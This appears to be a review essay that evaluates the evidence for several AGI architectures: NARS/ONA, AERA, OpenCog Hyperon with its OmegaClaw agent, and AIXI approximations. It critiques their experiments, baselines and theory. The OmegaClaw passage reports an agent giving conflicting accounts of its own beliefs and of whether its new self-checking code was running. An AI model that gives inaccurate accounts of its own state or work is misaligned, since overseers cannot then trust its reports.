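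The set-up handicapped both programs. The Q-learner received every reward and penalty, including −100 for stepping off the cliff, but ONA received a signal only when it completed the task. On Frozen Lake the only reward comes at the goal, so the two received equal feedback there. The Q-learner moved its estimates 70% of the way towards each new outcome, a poor choice for slippery ice, where the same move can have different results. Its share of random actions also fell from 100% to about 6% within 300 attempts, whether or not it had ever reached the goal.

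Beikmohammadi and Magnússon acknowledge that other settings might have helped, but object that settings tuned to one environment should not count in a test of generality. That is the right rule for testing learning breadth, and it counts in ONA's favor that it ran on nearly the same default settings throughout. The Flappy Bird result, however, counts against ONA, because the Q-learner won with a less informative input. The researchers rounded the bird's two distances from the next gap for both programs, but for the Q-learner they also dropped the signs and added the numbers together, so its input did not distinguish a bird above the gap from one below it. In the grid tasks, both programs received each situation as a bare number. ONA's input did not include the fact that square 5 is next to square 6, so it had no structure to reason about.

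### When the controls are reversed

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) describes a test closer to what NARS is for. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Once a program could balance the pole for an average of 195 steps over 100 attempts, the researchers reversed the controls. Once it had learned the reversed controls, they switched them back. They tested ONA and four RL methods, including table-based Q-learning and a double deep Q-network, which replaces the table with neural networks.

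All five did far worse as soon as the controls changed. According to the paper's abstract, only ONA performed about as well in the third phase as in the first. But according to the discussion section, the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network reached the required standard faster after each switch than in the phase before. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a program that reaches the same standard sooner in the third phase than in the first would normally count as having recovered.

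There is also less evidence for ONA. It had five runs, compared with 30 for most of the others, because Eberding and colleagues considered its behaviour deterministic. They gave ONA an extra action, not pushing at all, and divided the pole's angle into four ranges by hand, two of them very narrow and centred on upright. The Q-learner had 12 equal ranges. Narrow ranges near the balance point give a program its designer's knowledge of where precision matters. The study is a good model for testing adaptation, but it does not establish that ONA adapts better than ordinary Q-learning.

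### Questions in ordinary language

NARS was built for reasoning with concepts, so question answering should suit it better than Pong. The bAbI tasks, from Facebook's AI laboratory, are 20 types of question about very short stories. Hammer (2015), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks*, gave OpenNARS worked examples of these tasks. Hammer translated the stories by hand into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and added background rules where necessary, such as the rule that an object someone has picked up is in the same place as that person. Hammer did not report a score on the benchmark's own test questions.

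Some answers also differed from the expected ones. In one story, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, and then takes some milk and an apple. When asked how many objects he was holding, OpenNARS answered one instead of two. Hammer describes this as fine for a system with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Translating into Narsese is laborious, and work from 2026 tries to make it easier. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a simpler language for programming NARS agents, on the grounds that Narsese has been too difficult to spread beyond specialists. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) presents 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each with a version in formal logic and a Narsese program that ONA can run. A converter produces the Narsese from the formal logic, but it sometimes changes the meaning. For example, it turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if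 A, then B" and "if A, then C", which together imply more than the original.

Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA's answer matched the correct one, so the collection can't be used to measure how often ONA reasons correctly. They also trained Phi-2, a small language model, to label the problems true, false or uncertain without producing any Narsese, but they give no accuracy figures. The collection and the trained model are tools for future experiments and add little to the evidence that NARS can reason well.

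### Are fixed tasks the wrong test?

Wang argues that AI's focus on problem solving confuses intelligence with skill, so by Wang's definition of intelligence, scores like these measure the wrong thing. A chess program that plays perfectly but never learns would be highly skilled but have no intelligence. This objection partly applies to the experiments above. Most had a fixed goal, used a few symbols chosen in advance and allowed thousands of trials, so a system designed to handle novelty and scarce resources had little chance to stand out.

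But people can measure the effects of adaptation by counting the trials a system needs on a new task, changing its goal halfway through, or comparing its answers after one second and after ten. If NARS adapts better than its rivals, it should outperform them on such tests when every system has the same information and time. Hammer lists changing goals and multiple goals among ONA's advantages but leaves experiments on them for later. Reversing the cart-pole controls did test adaptation, and ONA had no clear lead.

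The premise that knowledge and time are limited excuses a wrong answer only if other systems could do no better with the same facts and time. The story about Daniel has four events, and Hammer had supplied rules for counting up to three objects. A few lines of ordinary code could get the right answer from that information, so the error counts against OpenNARS by Wang's own standard.

### AERA and the learned interview

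In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues adopt Wang's definition of intelligence but want to build controllers for machines such as robots and power grids. An AERA system starts from a *seed*, a small program containing a few goals, the commands the system can give, the kinds of input it receives and some simple models of what its commands do. The system has to learn the rest from experience.

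AERA stores its knowledge as many small causal models. Each has a cause on the left, an effect on the right and equations that connect their values. For example, if a robot hand at position 3 is told to move by 2 and ends up at position 5, a model of this event could have the equation *new position = old position + distance*. AERA can run the model forwards to predict where the hand will be, or backwards to find the distance needed to reach a desired position.

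AERA starts learning when a prediction fails or a goal is achieved unexpectedly. It discards the recent inputs that its models already explain, then tries the remaining ones as causes of the unexpected event, replacing particular values with variables. The equations relating these variables must be linear and fit one of a few templates that the designers wrote. AERA learns conditions through models whose effect is the success or failure of another model. For example, moving the hand moves a cube only if the hand has already gripped it. AERA tracks how often each model is right and removes the ones that do badly.

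The main demonstration used a simulated video call in which two people saw each other as animated figures, with a table of objects between them. AERA received their tracked movements and the output of a speech recogniser. In the first experiment, one person told the other to move coloured blocks, using about a dozen words. After watching for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 conversational turns, AERA could take over either role without mistakes.

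The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and sentences such as "Plastic is made from petroleum." AERA started without a grammar. It watched people hold interviews for about 20 hours, or roughly 8,000 turns, and then conducted the interview in either role, with correct word order, pointing and timing. Nivel and colleagues found no errors in recordings that lasted tens of minutes for each role. When the human interviewee deliberately gave long answers, AERA interrupted because it predicted that the interview would run over its time limit. It had seen people interrupt near the end of an interview, but had not seen this situation.

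This is more impressive than any learning in the ONA experiments, because AERA worked out sentence patterns, gestures and turn-taking together from a stream of observations. But it had plenty of help. The seed included the categories of object and speech, and the software discarded all but 100 permitted words. AERA watched two of its own developers, who knew which behaviour it was supposed to learn, and one of them was also its partner in the test. The team judged the errors from its own videos and did not compare AERA with any other method, so nobody knows how well a simpler learner would have done with the same data.

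The demonstration also fell short of the "recursive self-improvement" in the title. AERA added and removed models of the conversation. The team had built functions that let the system model its own operation, but the agent in the demonstration did not use them for self-control. Eberding and colleagues later argued that AERA should cope well with reversed controls, because it sets aside reliable models that suddenly fail and reloads them when the old conditions return, but they left that test for future work.

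Both experiments were conversations about objects on a table, which is too narrow a range to establish that AERA can learn broadly. Nivel and colleagues wrote that it was too early to claim that AERA would scale, and their figures give some reason for caution. Between the two experiments, the vocabulary grew about eightfold, while the observation time grew 480-fold. They attribute the increase to the number of ways words can combine, which would be vastly larger in ordinary conversation.

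## Combining many methods in one memory: OpenCog and Hyperon

NARS and AERA each rely mainly on one way of representing and learning about the world. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and a leading figure in the AGI community, doubts that any single method will be enough. His OpenCog project runs several methods on one shared memory, in the hope that each can help when another gets stuck. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the project back to Webmind, a system from the late 1990s. Webmind's successor was Novamente, which Pei Wang also worked on. The team released large parts of Novamente's code as OpenCog in 2008. Hyperon is a newer version, rewritten almost from scratch. OpenCog is the software, and CogPrime is Goertzel's design for a mind that would run on it.

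### Several methods, one memory

The shared memory, AtomSpace, consists of nodes and links, both called atoms. A link can join any number of nodes, not just two as in an ordinary graph, and can also point to other links. AtomSpace can therefore store "Anna doubts that Bob smokes" by linking Anna to the link that records Bob's smoking. Atoms also carry numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true.

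Four kinds of method read and change these atoms:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) chains uncertain statements that share a term, much as NARS does, and gives each conclusion a strength and a confidence.
- MOSES learns programs by evolution. It varies small programs, tests them and builds the next round from the best.
- Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) gives each atom a short-term importance, which guides how much processing it gets, and a long-term importance, which guides whether it stays in fast memory. Importance works like money, which useful atoms earn and partly pass on to their neighbours.
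- Neural networks contribute skills such as perception and language.

The methods are combined because most of them face too many possibilities when they work alone. With 1,000 statements in memory, PLN could start by combining any of about 500,000 pairs. If ECAN narrows the choice to the 30 most important statements, only 435 pairs remain. PLN can in turn help ECAN by raising the importance of surprising conclusions. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) uses the term *cognitive synergy* for the way processes that control the same system help one another past bottlenecks.

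According to *Patterns of Cognition* (2021), calculating the best possible allocation of attention would take far too much computation, so OpenCog's ECAN instead spreads importance along links, a crude approximation that needs little computation.

### What Hyperon and MeTTa add

The older OpenCog was hard to use, did not scale well and ran much more slowly than the neural networks its developers tried to connect to it. Hyperon's main addition is a programming language called MeTTa, whose programs are stored as atoms in AtomSpace. A MeTTa program can therefore search, reason about and rewrite programs, including itself, as it can any other knowledge.

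In one of the team's examples, the memory holds two facts, that Fritz croaks and that Fritz eats flies, and two rules:

```
(= (frog $x) (and (croaks $x) (eats_flies $x)))
(= (green $x) (frog $x))
```

Suppose a user asks for something green. MeTTa looks for a rule whose left side matches `(green $x)` and replaces the question with `(frog $x)`. The other rule turns this into a search for something that croaks and eats flies. The stored fact about croaking matches when `$x` is Fritz, and Fritz also eats flies, so the answer is Fritz. MeTTa has no facts about Sam, so if the user asks whether Sam is green, it returns the unresolved condition that Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false". Another process could then investigate that condition.

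Older logic languages can answer the question about Fritz too. MeTTa is meant to improve on them by keeping rules, facts and programs in one place where all the methods can use them. Developers can also wrap a neural network so that it answers the same kind of query as AtomSpace.

A distributed version of AtomSpace has held 300 million atoms on five servers. Goertzel and colleagues describe its response times as encouraging but give no figures. Like Soar's 100,000 learned rules, the number of atoms is evidence of capacity rather than ability. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, lists two challenges for Hyperon: storing as much information as language models do, and avoiding the brittleness of hand-made symbols and rules.

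### Testing two parts together

The most direct tests of cognitive synergy involve PLN and ECAN. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014) tested the pair on two standard problems for Markov logic networks, an established method of probabilistic reasoning. The smaller problem was to estimate people's risk of cancer from facts about smoking and friendship. PLN gave Edward a probability of 0.62, Anna 0.50, and Bob and Frank 0.45 each. Markov logic gave them 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. The larger problem was to sort research papers by topic. ECAN added little on either problem, and the researchers suggested that it would help more if the program had to sift through irrelevant facts.

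In 2016 the team tried this by adding groups of unrelated smokers and their friends to the smaller problem. With ECAN, the time PLN needed to reach the right conclusions, averaged over 100 runs, stayed in about the same range even as the number of irrelevant facts grew. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach those conclusions once there was an appreciable amount of irrelevant information.

This is a proper ablation and the best evidence that two parts of OpenCog can help each other, but the team designed the problem to suit ECAN after finding that it added little on the standard problems. They also modified ECAN during the work and switched PLN from reasoning backwards from the question, as it had in 2014, to reasoning forwards from the available facts in 2016. Backward reasoning might have ignored the unrelated people without ECAN, but the team did not report that comparison, or one with Markov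 logic on the new problem.

### Pets, diamonds and robots

OpenCog's early agents included virtual dogs in online worlds. A player demonstrated a behaviour, and the dog tried variations and kept the ones the player praised. By 2010, Goertzel had taught these dogs to fetch, dribble a football and do a simple dance.

The dogs could also answer questions about what they saw. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues give the example "What is next to the tree?" in *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*. A parser turns the question into a location statement with a blank for the answer. The program searches AtomSpace for a matching statement, finds that a red ball is next to the tree, and fills in the blank. A language generator then produces the sentence "The red ball is next to the tree."

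The dog's knowledge of its surroundings also helps it interpret pronouns. If a player mentions a tree and a ball and then says "Grab it", the standard method first takes "it" to mean the tree, but the dog picks the ball because it cannot grab a tree. The team used hand-written rules to translate between sentences and memory, and considered them a stopgap. The evidence consists of worked examples and videos, with no success rate or baseline.

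Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023), in *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*, measured the reward their agent, ROCCA, earned in the video game Minecraft before and after learning. ROCCA had to fetch a key, enter a locked house and collect diamonds. It first acted at random for 50 steps, then spent a few hours looking for patterns in what had happened, such as that going to the house while holding the key usually gets the agent inside. PLN joined these patterns into a three-step plan: go to the key, go to the house, go to the diamonds. ROCCA earned a total reward of about 5 in the first 50 steps and two to four times as much in the next 50.

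ROCCA learned the plan from very little experience, but the designers had made the task much easier by making "go to the key" a single action, so the agent did not have to learn to find the key or walk to it. If the three actions in the plan were the only ones available, there would be 27 possible three-step sequences. The only baseline was the agent's random behaviour. Geisweiller and Yusuf left a rigorous evaluation for later and cautioned that the result might not carry over to other environments. They also left out ECAN, so the experiment tested only part of the OpenCog design.

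There is less evidence from robots and biology. Goertzel worked with David Hanson on Sophia, a humanoid robot that many people thought was as human as it looked. He has since written that Sophia ran some interesting AI subsystems but was less savvy and self-aware than it appeared, and he gives no test results. In a 2015 biology case study by Goertzel and colleagues, MOSES found patterns in gene-activity data and PLN generalised them using existing biological knowledge. The study illustrated how the two methods could work together, but it was not a controlled test of whether they work better together than alone.

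### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw, introduced in 2026, connects a large language model to AtomSpace. According to its code documentation, ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, the core is about 200 lines of MeTTa and the default language model is Anthropic's Claude. Patrick Hammer, who also developed ONA, wrote the first version. The program runs continuously and keeps a long-term memory, so it can return to old topics without a prompt.

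Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* gives the most detailed account of an OmegaClaw agent at work. Goertzel had used language models to write a mathematical paper arguing that honesty usually benefits intelligent agents that can modify themselves. The agent, Max Botnick, objected that the argument assumed an agent could detect its own false beliefs. Botnick cited an earlier audit in which a colleague had found errors in Botnick's beliefs about itself, and proposed regular checks for contradictions between different parts of its memory. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about such checks.

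The objection was a good one, but this is the builder's account of a single conversation, with no benchmark and no baseline. Some details also conflict. The agent first reported that the outside challenge had exposed five of its seven beliefs as inflated, but later said it had exposed two. Goertzel writes in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but when he asked it about this a few days later, it replied that the scheduled checks were "validated but dormant" and that its new code was not yet running in its main loop.

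It is also unclear how much AtomSpace contributed. Goertzel describes the agent's use of Hyperon's reasoning as fairly light, and a language model can criticise a paper's assumptions without that reasoning. A fair test would be to give the same language model the same records in an ordinary text file and see whether its answers got worse.

### Why an unfinished system might score poorly

None of these systems contained the whole OpenCog design. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) argue that results from such partial systems could be misleading. They imagine a human-level system that needs ten components. With only eight it would be badly impaired, and with six it might do hardly anything. The number ten is only illustrative, and they expect different designs to need different parts.

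Goertzel and Wigmore's argument is strongest when combined with a second assumption, that for any given task a simpler program can beat the unfinished general system. They find this plausible because a component that must work with many others needs extra flexibility, which makes it harder to build and helps only once the others are there. They found this in their own work on OpenCog. By analogy, a car without a gearbox is less useful than a bicycle, even though the finished car will be much faster. If both assumptions hold, specialised programs will beat the unfinished system on every intermediate test, even if the general design is right. They conclude that AGI developers should not worry too much about impressive intermediate results, though they would welcome a good way to measure progress.

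The problem is that a wrong design would also score poorly. Bayes' rule shows how much a low score should change the odds that a design is right:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{right design})}{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{wrong design})}$$

If an unfinished system has a 95% chance of a low score whether or not its design is right, the fraction is 1 and a low score doesn't change the odds. The argument can therefore explain OpenCog's modest results, but it gives no reason to think that the design is right. It applies equally to any other unfinished design. The builders of such a design could work for decades without learning that they were wrong, and if the finished system failed, they could decide that it needed another component.

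Brains also give some reason to doubt the first assumption, despite Goertzel and Wigmore's suggestion that two thirds of a human brain might not be much use. The human brain evolved through a long series of simpler ones, each of which had to keep an animal alive. People with brain damage often keep many abilities. A neuropsychologist who commented on the article wrote that tests can reliably measure a patient's difficulty with planning, although it is often hard to tell which underlying process has failed.

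Another commenter, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, thought the problem might be even worse than Goertzel and Wigmore suggested. If small changes can ruin a system, it needs the right details inside its components as well as the right components. Developers might then be unable to get from a poor system to a good one by gradual tuning. Loosemore proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human mind. Goertzel agreed that the details inside components matter but thought careful analysis could still find a design that works.

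### Measuring progress before the system is complete

In the same discussion, Goertzel accepted that testing systems on a wide variety of unannounced tasks could be fair. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until they were nearly complete, and then improve suddenly. If so, the test would give their builders little useful feedback before then.

His more recent proposal is easier to test. In 2026, Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, argued that a worthwhile component should improve some measurable abilities as soon as developers add it, even if the largest gains come later. He proposes adding one component at a time to an OmegaClaw system, comparing the versions before and after, and rejecting components that don't help. To detect synergy between components X and Y, developers would test four versions: with neither, with X, with Y and with both. If *S*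 is a version's score, the synergy is

$$S_{XY} - S_X - S_Y + S_0$$

Suppose the system scores 40 with neither component, 45 with X and 43 with Y. If their benefits simply added up, it would score 48 with both. A score of 60 would mean 12 points of synergy.

This largely answers the objection, because developers can look for synergy between two components long before they have all ten. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 versions, but testing them alone and in pairs would take only 56. This method could miss a benefit that appears only when all ten are present, but if pair after pair showed no synergy, it would be harder to believe that the complete set would work. The theory also makes predictions about particular pairs, in a table in *OpenCog Hyperon* that lists which processes should help which and marks some pairs as having no significant direct synergy.

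Goertzel also suggests replacing one component with a perfect version to find out what is limiting the system's performance. For example, if an agent keeps getting lost in a maze, developers could give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was the problem, and if it still gets lost, the problem is probably its planning.

When Goertzel made these proposals, his team did not yet have the necessary tests. He planned ten environments, including a maze and a virtual science laboratory, with specialised programs as baselines and hidden problems to prevent memorisation. He acknowledged that the components might fail to produce synergy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people on separate cognitive abilities. Tests based on it could provide a check from outside the project,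 though developers would still need ablations to show which component caused an improvement. They would also need to choose the tasks and predict which pairs of components should help each other before running the tests, to avoid the main weakness of the 2016 experiment with PLN and ECAN.

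## Universal prediction and planning: AIXI and its working approximations

Goertzel's team starts from components and hopes that the right combination will prove general. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, started instead by defining a general agent. His AIXI, defined in 2000, is meant to learn to act well in any environment that a program could simulate, given unlimited computing power. Other researchers have since built reduced versions that run on real computers. Mathematicians can prove theorems about AIXI's generality, which they can't do for Soar or OpenCog, but some of the results they hoped to prove turned out to be false.

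### Predicting with every program

AIXI's predictions come from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method assumes only that some program generates the data. It considers every program for a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) and discards those whose output conflicts with the data so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power −*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so shorter programs count more.

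Suppose only two programs fit the data. Program A is 10 bits long and predicts that the next bit is 1. Program B is 12 bits long and predicts 0. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so the probability of a 1 is 0.8. If the next bit is 0, the method discards program A. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, and the method adds up all their weights.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the shortest program that generates a stream of data is *N* bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than *N* errors and then predicts the rest perfectly. A similar result covers data with some randomness. Over an endless sequence, the expected squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities. For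 a 1,000-bit program, about as long as 125 characters of text, the total is at most about 693. Because the total is finite even though the sequence never ends, the gaps must shrink towards zero.

### From prediction to action

AIXI treats each program as a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. At step *t* it picks the action

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

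Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is how many steps the agent looks ahead. *U* is the universal machine, and *q* is a program of length *ℓ(q)*. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest value.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce the history and then continue with one particular future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. In the alternating sums and maxima, each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum represents the agent choosing the best action at a later step, given what it has seen by then.

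Suppose programs A and B now describe a room with two doors. In A, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives nothing. In B, the left door gives nothing and the right door gives 10. If the agent can make only one more choice, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the right door. AIXI opens the right door, although it will probably find nothing. When more choices remain, the calculation also includes how the agent could use what it learns, so AIXI has no separate rule for exploring.

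No computer can carry out this calculation. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing will ever print something or run forever. A computer can approach AIXI's choice by testing more programs for longer, but it can't determine when it has tested enough. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most time *t* per step. With *l* = 100, it would still have to run more than 10³⁰ programs before every action.

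### A version that runs on a workstation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. It considers a much smaller family of models instead of all programs, and samples possible futures instead of evaluating them all.

The agent turns its whole history into bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. For each context, meaning a particular pattern of recent bits, it counts the zeros (*a*) and ones (*b*) that have followed. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator turns these counts into a probability:

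$$P(\text{next bit is }1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

After three ones and one zero, the probability of a one is 3.5/5 = 0.7. It is 0.5 with no data and 0.75 after a single one, and it never reaches 0 or 1.

The harder problem is deciding how many recent bits matter. Suppose the agent has seen 010101010. A model that ignores context uses only the overall counts, which are four ones and four zeros after the first bit, so it predicts a one with probability 0.5. A model that conditions on the previous bit predicts a one with probability 4.5/5 = 0.9, because a one followed a zero all four times. It also gave the eight bits after the first 70 times the probability that the context-free model did. If both models began with equal weight, their mixture predicts a one with probability (70 × 0.9 + 0.5)/71, or about 0.89.

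Context-tree weighting (CTW) does this for every model that looks back up to *D* bits, including models that look further back in some situations than in others. Models with more branches start with less weight, much as longer programs do in AIXI. For *D* = 5 there are already 458,330 models, and the experiments used values of *D* from 32 to 96. The algorithm remains fast because the models share their counts. For each context *n*, it calculates

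$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

*P_KT(n)* is the probability of the bits seen in that context if no earlier bit matters. *P_n0* and *P_n1* are the same calculation for the two longer contexts formed by adding a 0 or a 1. Each new bit changes at most *D* + 1 contexts, however many models there are.

To choose an action, the agent uses the mixture as a simulator, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the present, picks actions, and draws observations and rewards at random from the predictions. When it reaches a situation that it has not yet simulated, it acts at random for the remaining steps. It then adds the total reward to the running averages for the actions it took. At each choice it takes the action with the highest score:

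$$\frac{\hat V_a}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

Here *V̂_a* is the average reward after action *a*, *α* and *β* are the smallest and largest possible rewards, *T* is the number of simulations that have reached this choice, *T_a* is the number that took action *a*, and *C* sets how much to explore. After 100 simulations, the square root is 0.30 for an action tried 50 times and 1.07 for one tried four times. The search therefore tries promising actions most often but keeps checking the others. In a maze with four actions and 16 possible observations, an exhaustive search eight steps ahead would check about 280 trillion futures, while 500 simulations were enough for MC-AIXI-CTW.

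Veness and colleagues also argue mathematically that, with enough experience and search, the agent's average reward should approach the best possible in some environments, though they say one step of the argument is not completely rigorous. In these environments, a fixed number of recent steps determine what is likely to happen next, the rules never change, and no mistake is permanent. This is a much smaller class of environments than AIXI was meant to cover.

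### Mazes, games and Pac-Man

The team tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. The agent began each problem without a model of the environment. The table lists how much experience and planning it needed to play nearly optimally. A cycle is one action and the environment's response.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward |
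|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-square maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

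In Tiger, one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give up one point to listen, which gives a report of the tiger's position that is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average, before subtracting the two points lost by listening. The agent had to learn from experience that getting more information was worth the lost points.

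In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round on average against an opponent who plays a perfect defensive strategy. The agent's average of 0.06 matches this limit after rounding. It learned this small game without being given the rules, but it needed five million cycles.

Tic-tac-toe shows the disadvantage of starting with so little built-in knowledge. The opponent moved at random, and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that the main difficulty was learning not to play on a filled square, a rule that a programmer could have supplied in one line. Since the agent makes at most five moves per game, 500,000 cycles amount to at least 100,000 games.

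The baselines were U-Tree, which groups histories that lead to similar rewards, and Active-LZ, which predicts with a data-compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every small problem. In rock-paper-scissors, it played optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ's published results were still below the optimum after 100 million. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because the team had to write its own implementation of U-Tree, which completed only 50,000 cycles in two days.

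The team also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that averaged the outcomes of random futures after each possible first action. On seven of the eight problems, the score stayed the same or fell slightly. In Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while sitting and stand up before opening a door, the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Most of the problems therefore tested prediction much more than planning.

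Pac-Man was far larger, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent saw nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and whether food was close, but not the whole maze. Its score rose with more experience and with more search. It learned to seek food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. This is some evidence that performance improves with scale, but it comes from one game whose best possible score is unknown.

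Together, the results are also evidence of learning breadth, since one program learned mazes, card games and Pac-Man. However, people chose the bit encoding, memory length, planning depth and exploration schedule separately for each task.

### Why larger observations defeat it

The memory of *D* bits covers less time when each observation is larger. In the cheese maze, each cycle takes 11 bits, so 96 bits cover more than eight cycles. In Pac-Man, each cycle takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover fewer than four. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels takes 400 bits, so 96 bits would hold less than a quarter of the previous image.

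A longer memory would not solve the problem, because the agent learns each context separately, much as table-based Q-learning does with each situation. In an unfamiliar context, it can only fall back on a shorter one, which contains the most recent bits, and these may not be the relevant ones. Veness and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

Later versions use better descriptions of the agent's history. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng let the agent predict from logical features of its history instead of only the latest bits. Their agent matched or beat U-Tree and another tree-based method on four small problems, and they also tested it on controlling an epidemic. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), this was the best approximation at the time,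 but its features were fixed at the start. The newer work lets people add knowledge while the agent runs. These changes make the method more practical by bringing back designers' knowledge.

### Scoring intelligence across all environments

AIXI also led to a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent with policy *π* is

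$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here *ν* is an environment, *K(ν)* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and *V* is the expected total reward the agent earns there, scaled between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. Like AIXI, the score is incomputable, but Legg and Veness (2011) derived a practical test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

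An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The objection is good if the score is supposed to measure usefulness, because a hospital would take a very long program to simulate, and running one well would therefore add almost nothing to the total.

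### The choice of machine

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free", but someone must still choose the universal machine, and a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. The choice matters little for prediction, because a program that translates between two machines has a fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee.

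The proof works for any policy a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. It uses a machine that gives a large weight to a punishing environment. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever does anything else.

Suppose the punishing environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, or 91% of the total. If AIXI acts, it gets nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so acting is worth at most 0.09. If doing nothing is worth more than 0.1, AIXI does nothing. While it does nothing, both possibilities predict the same observations, so the punishing environment keeps its 91% weight. AIXI would have to act to discover that the punishment isn't real, but its calculation rules that out.

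AIXI on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure. If the measure uses that machine instead, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also examined the older claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

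Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and an ordinary programming language might work well. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" that excludes such machines. One proposal is to require that each machine can imitate the other with a short program, but in the example above, the punishing machine needs only four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

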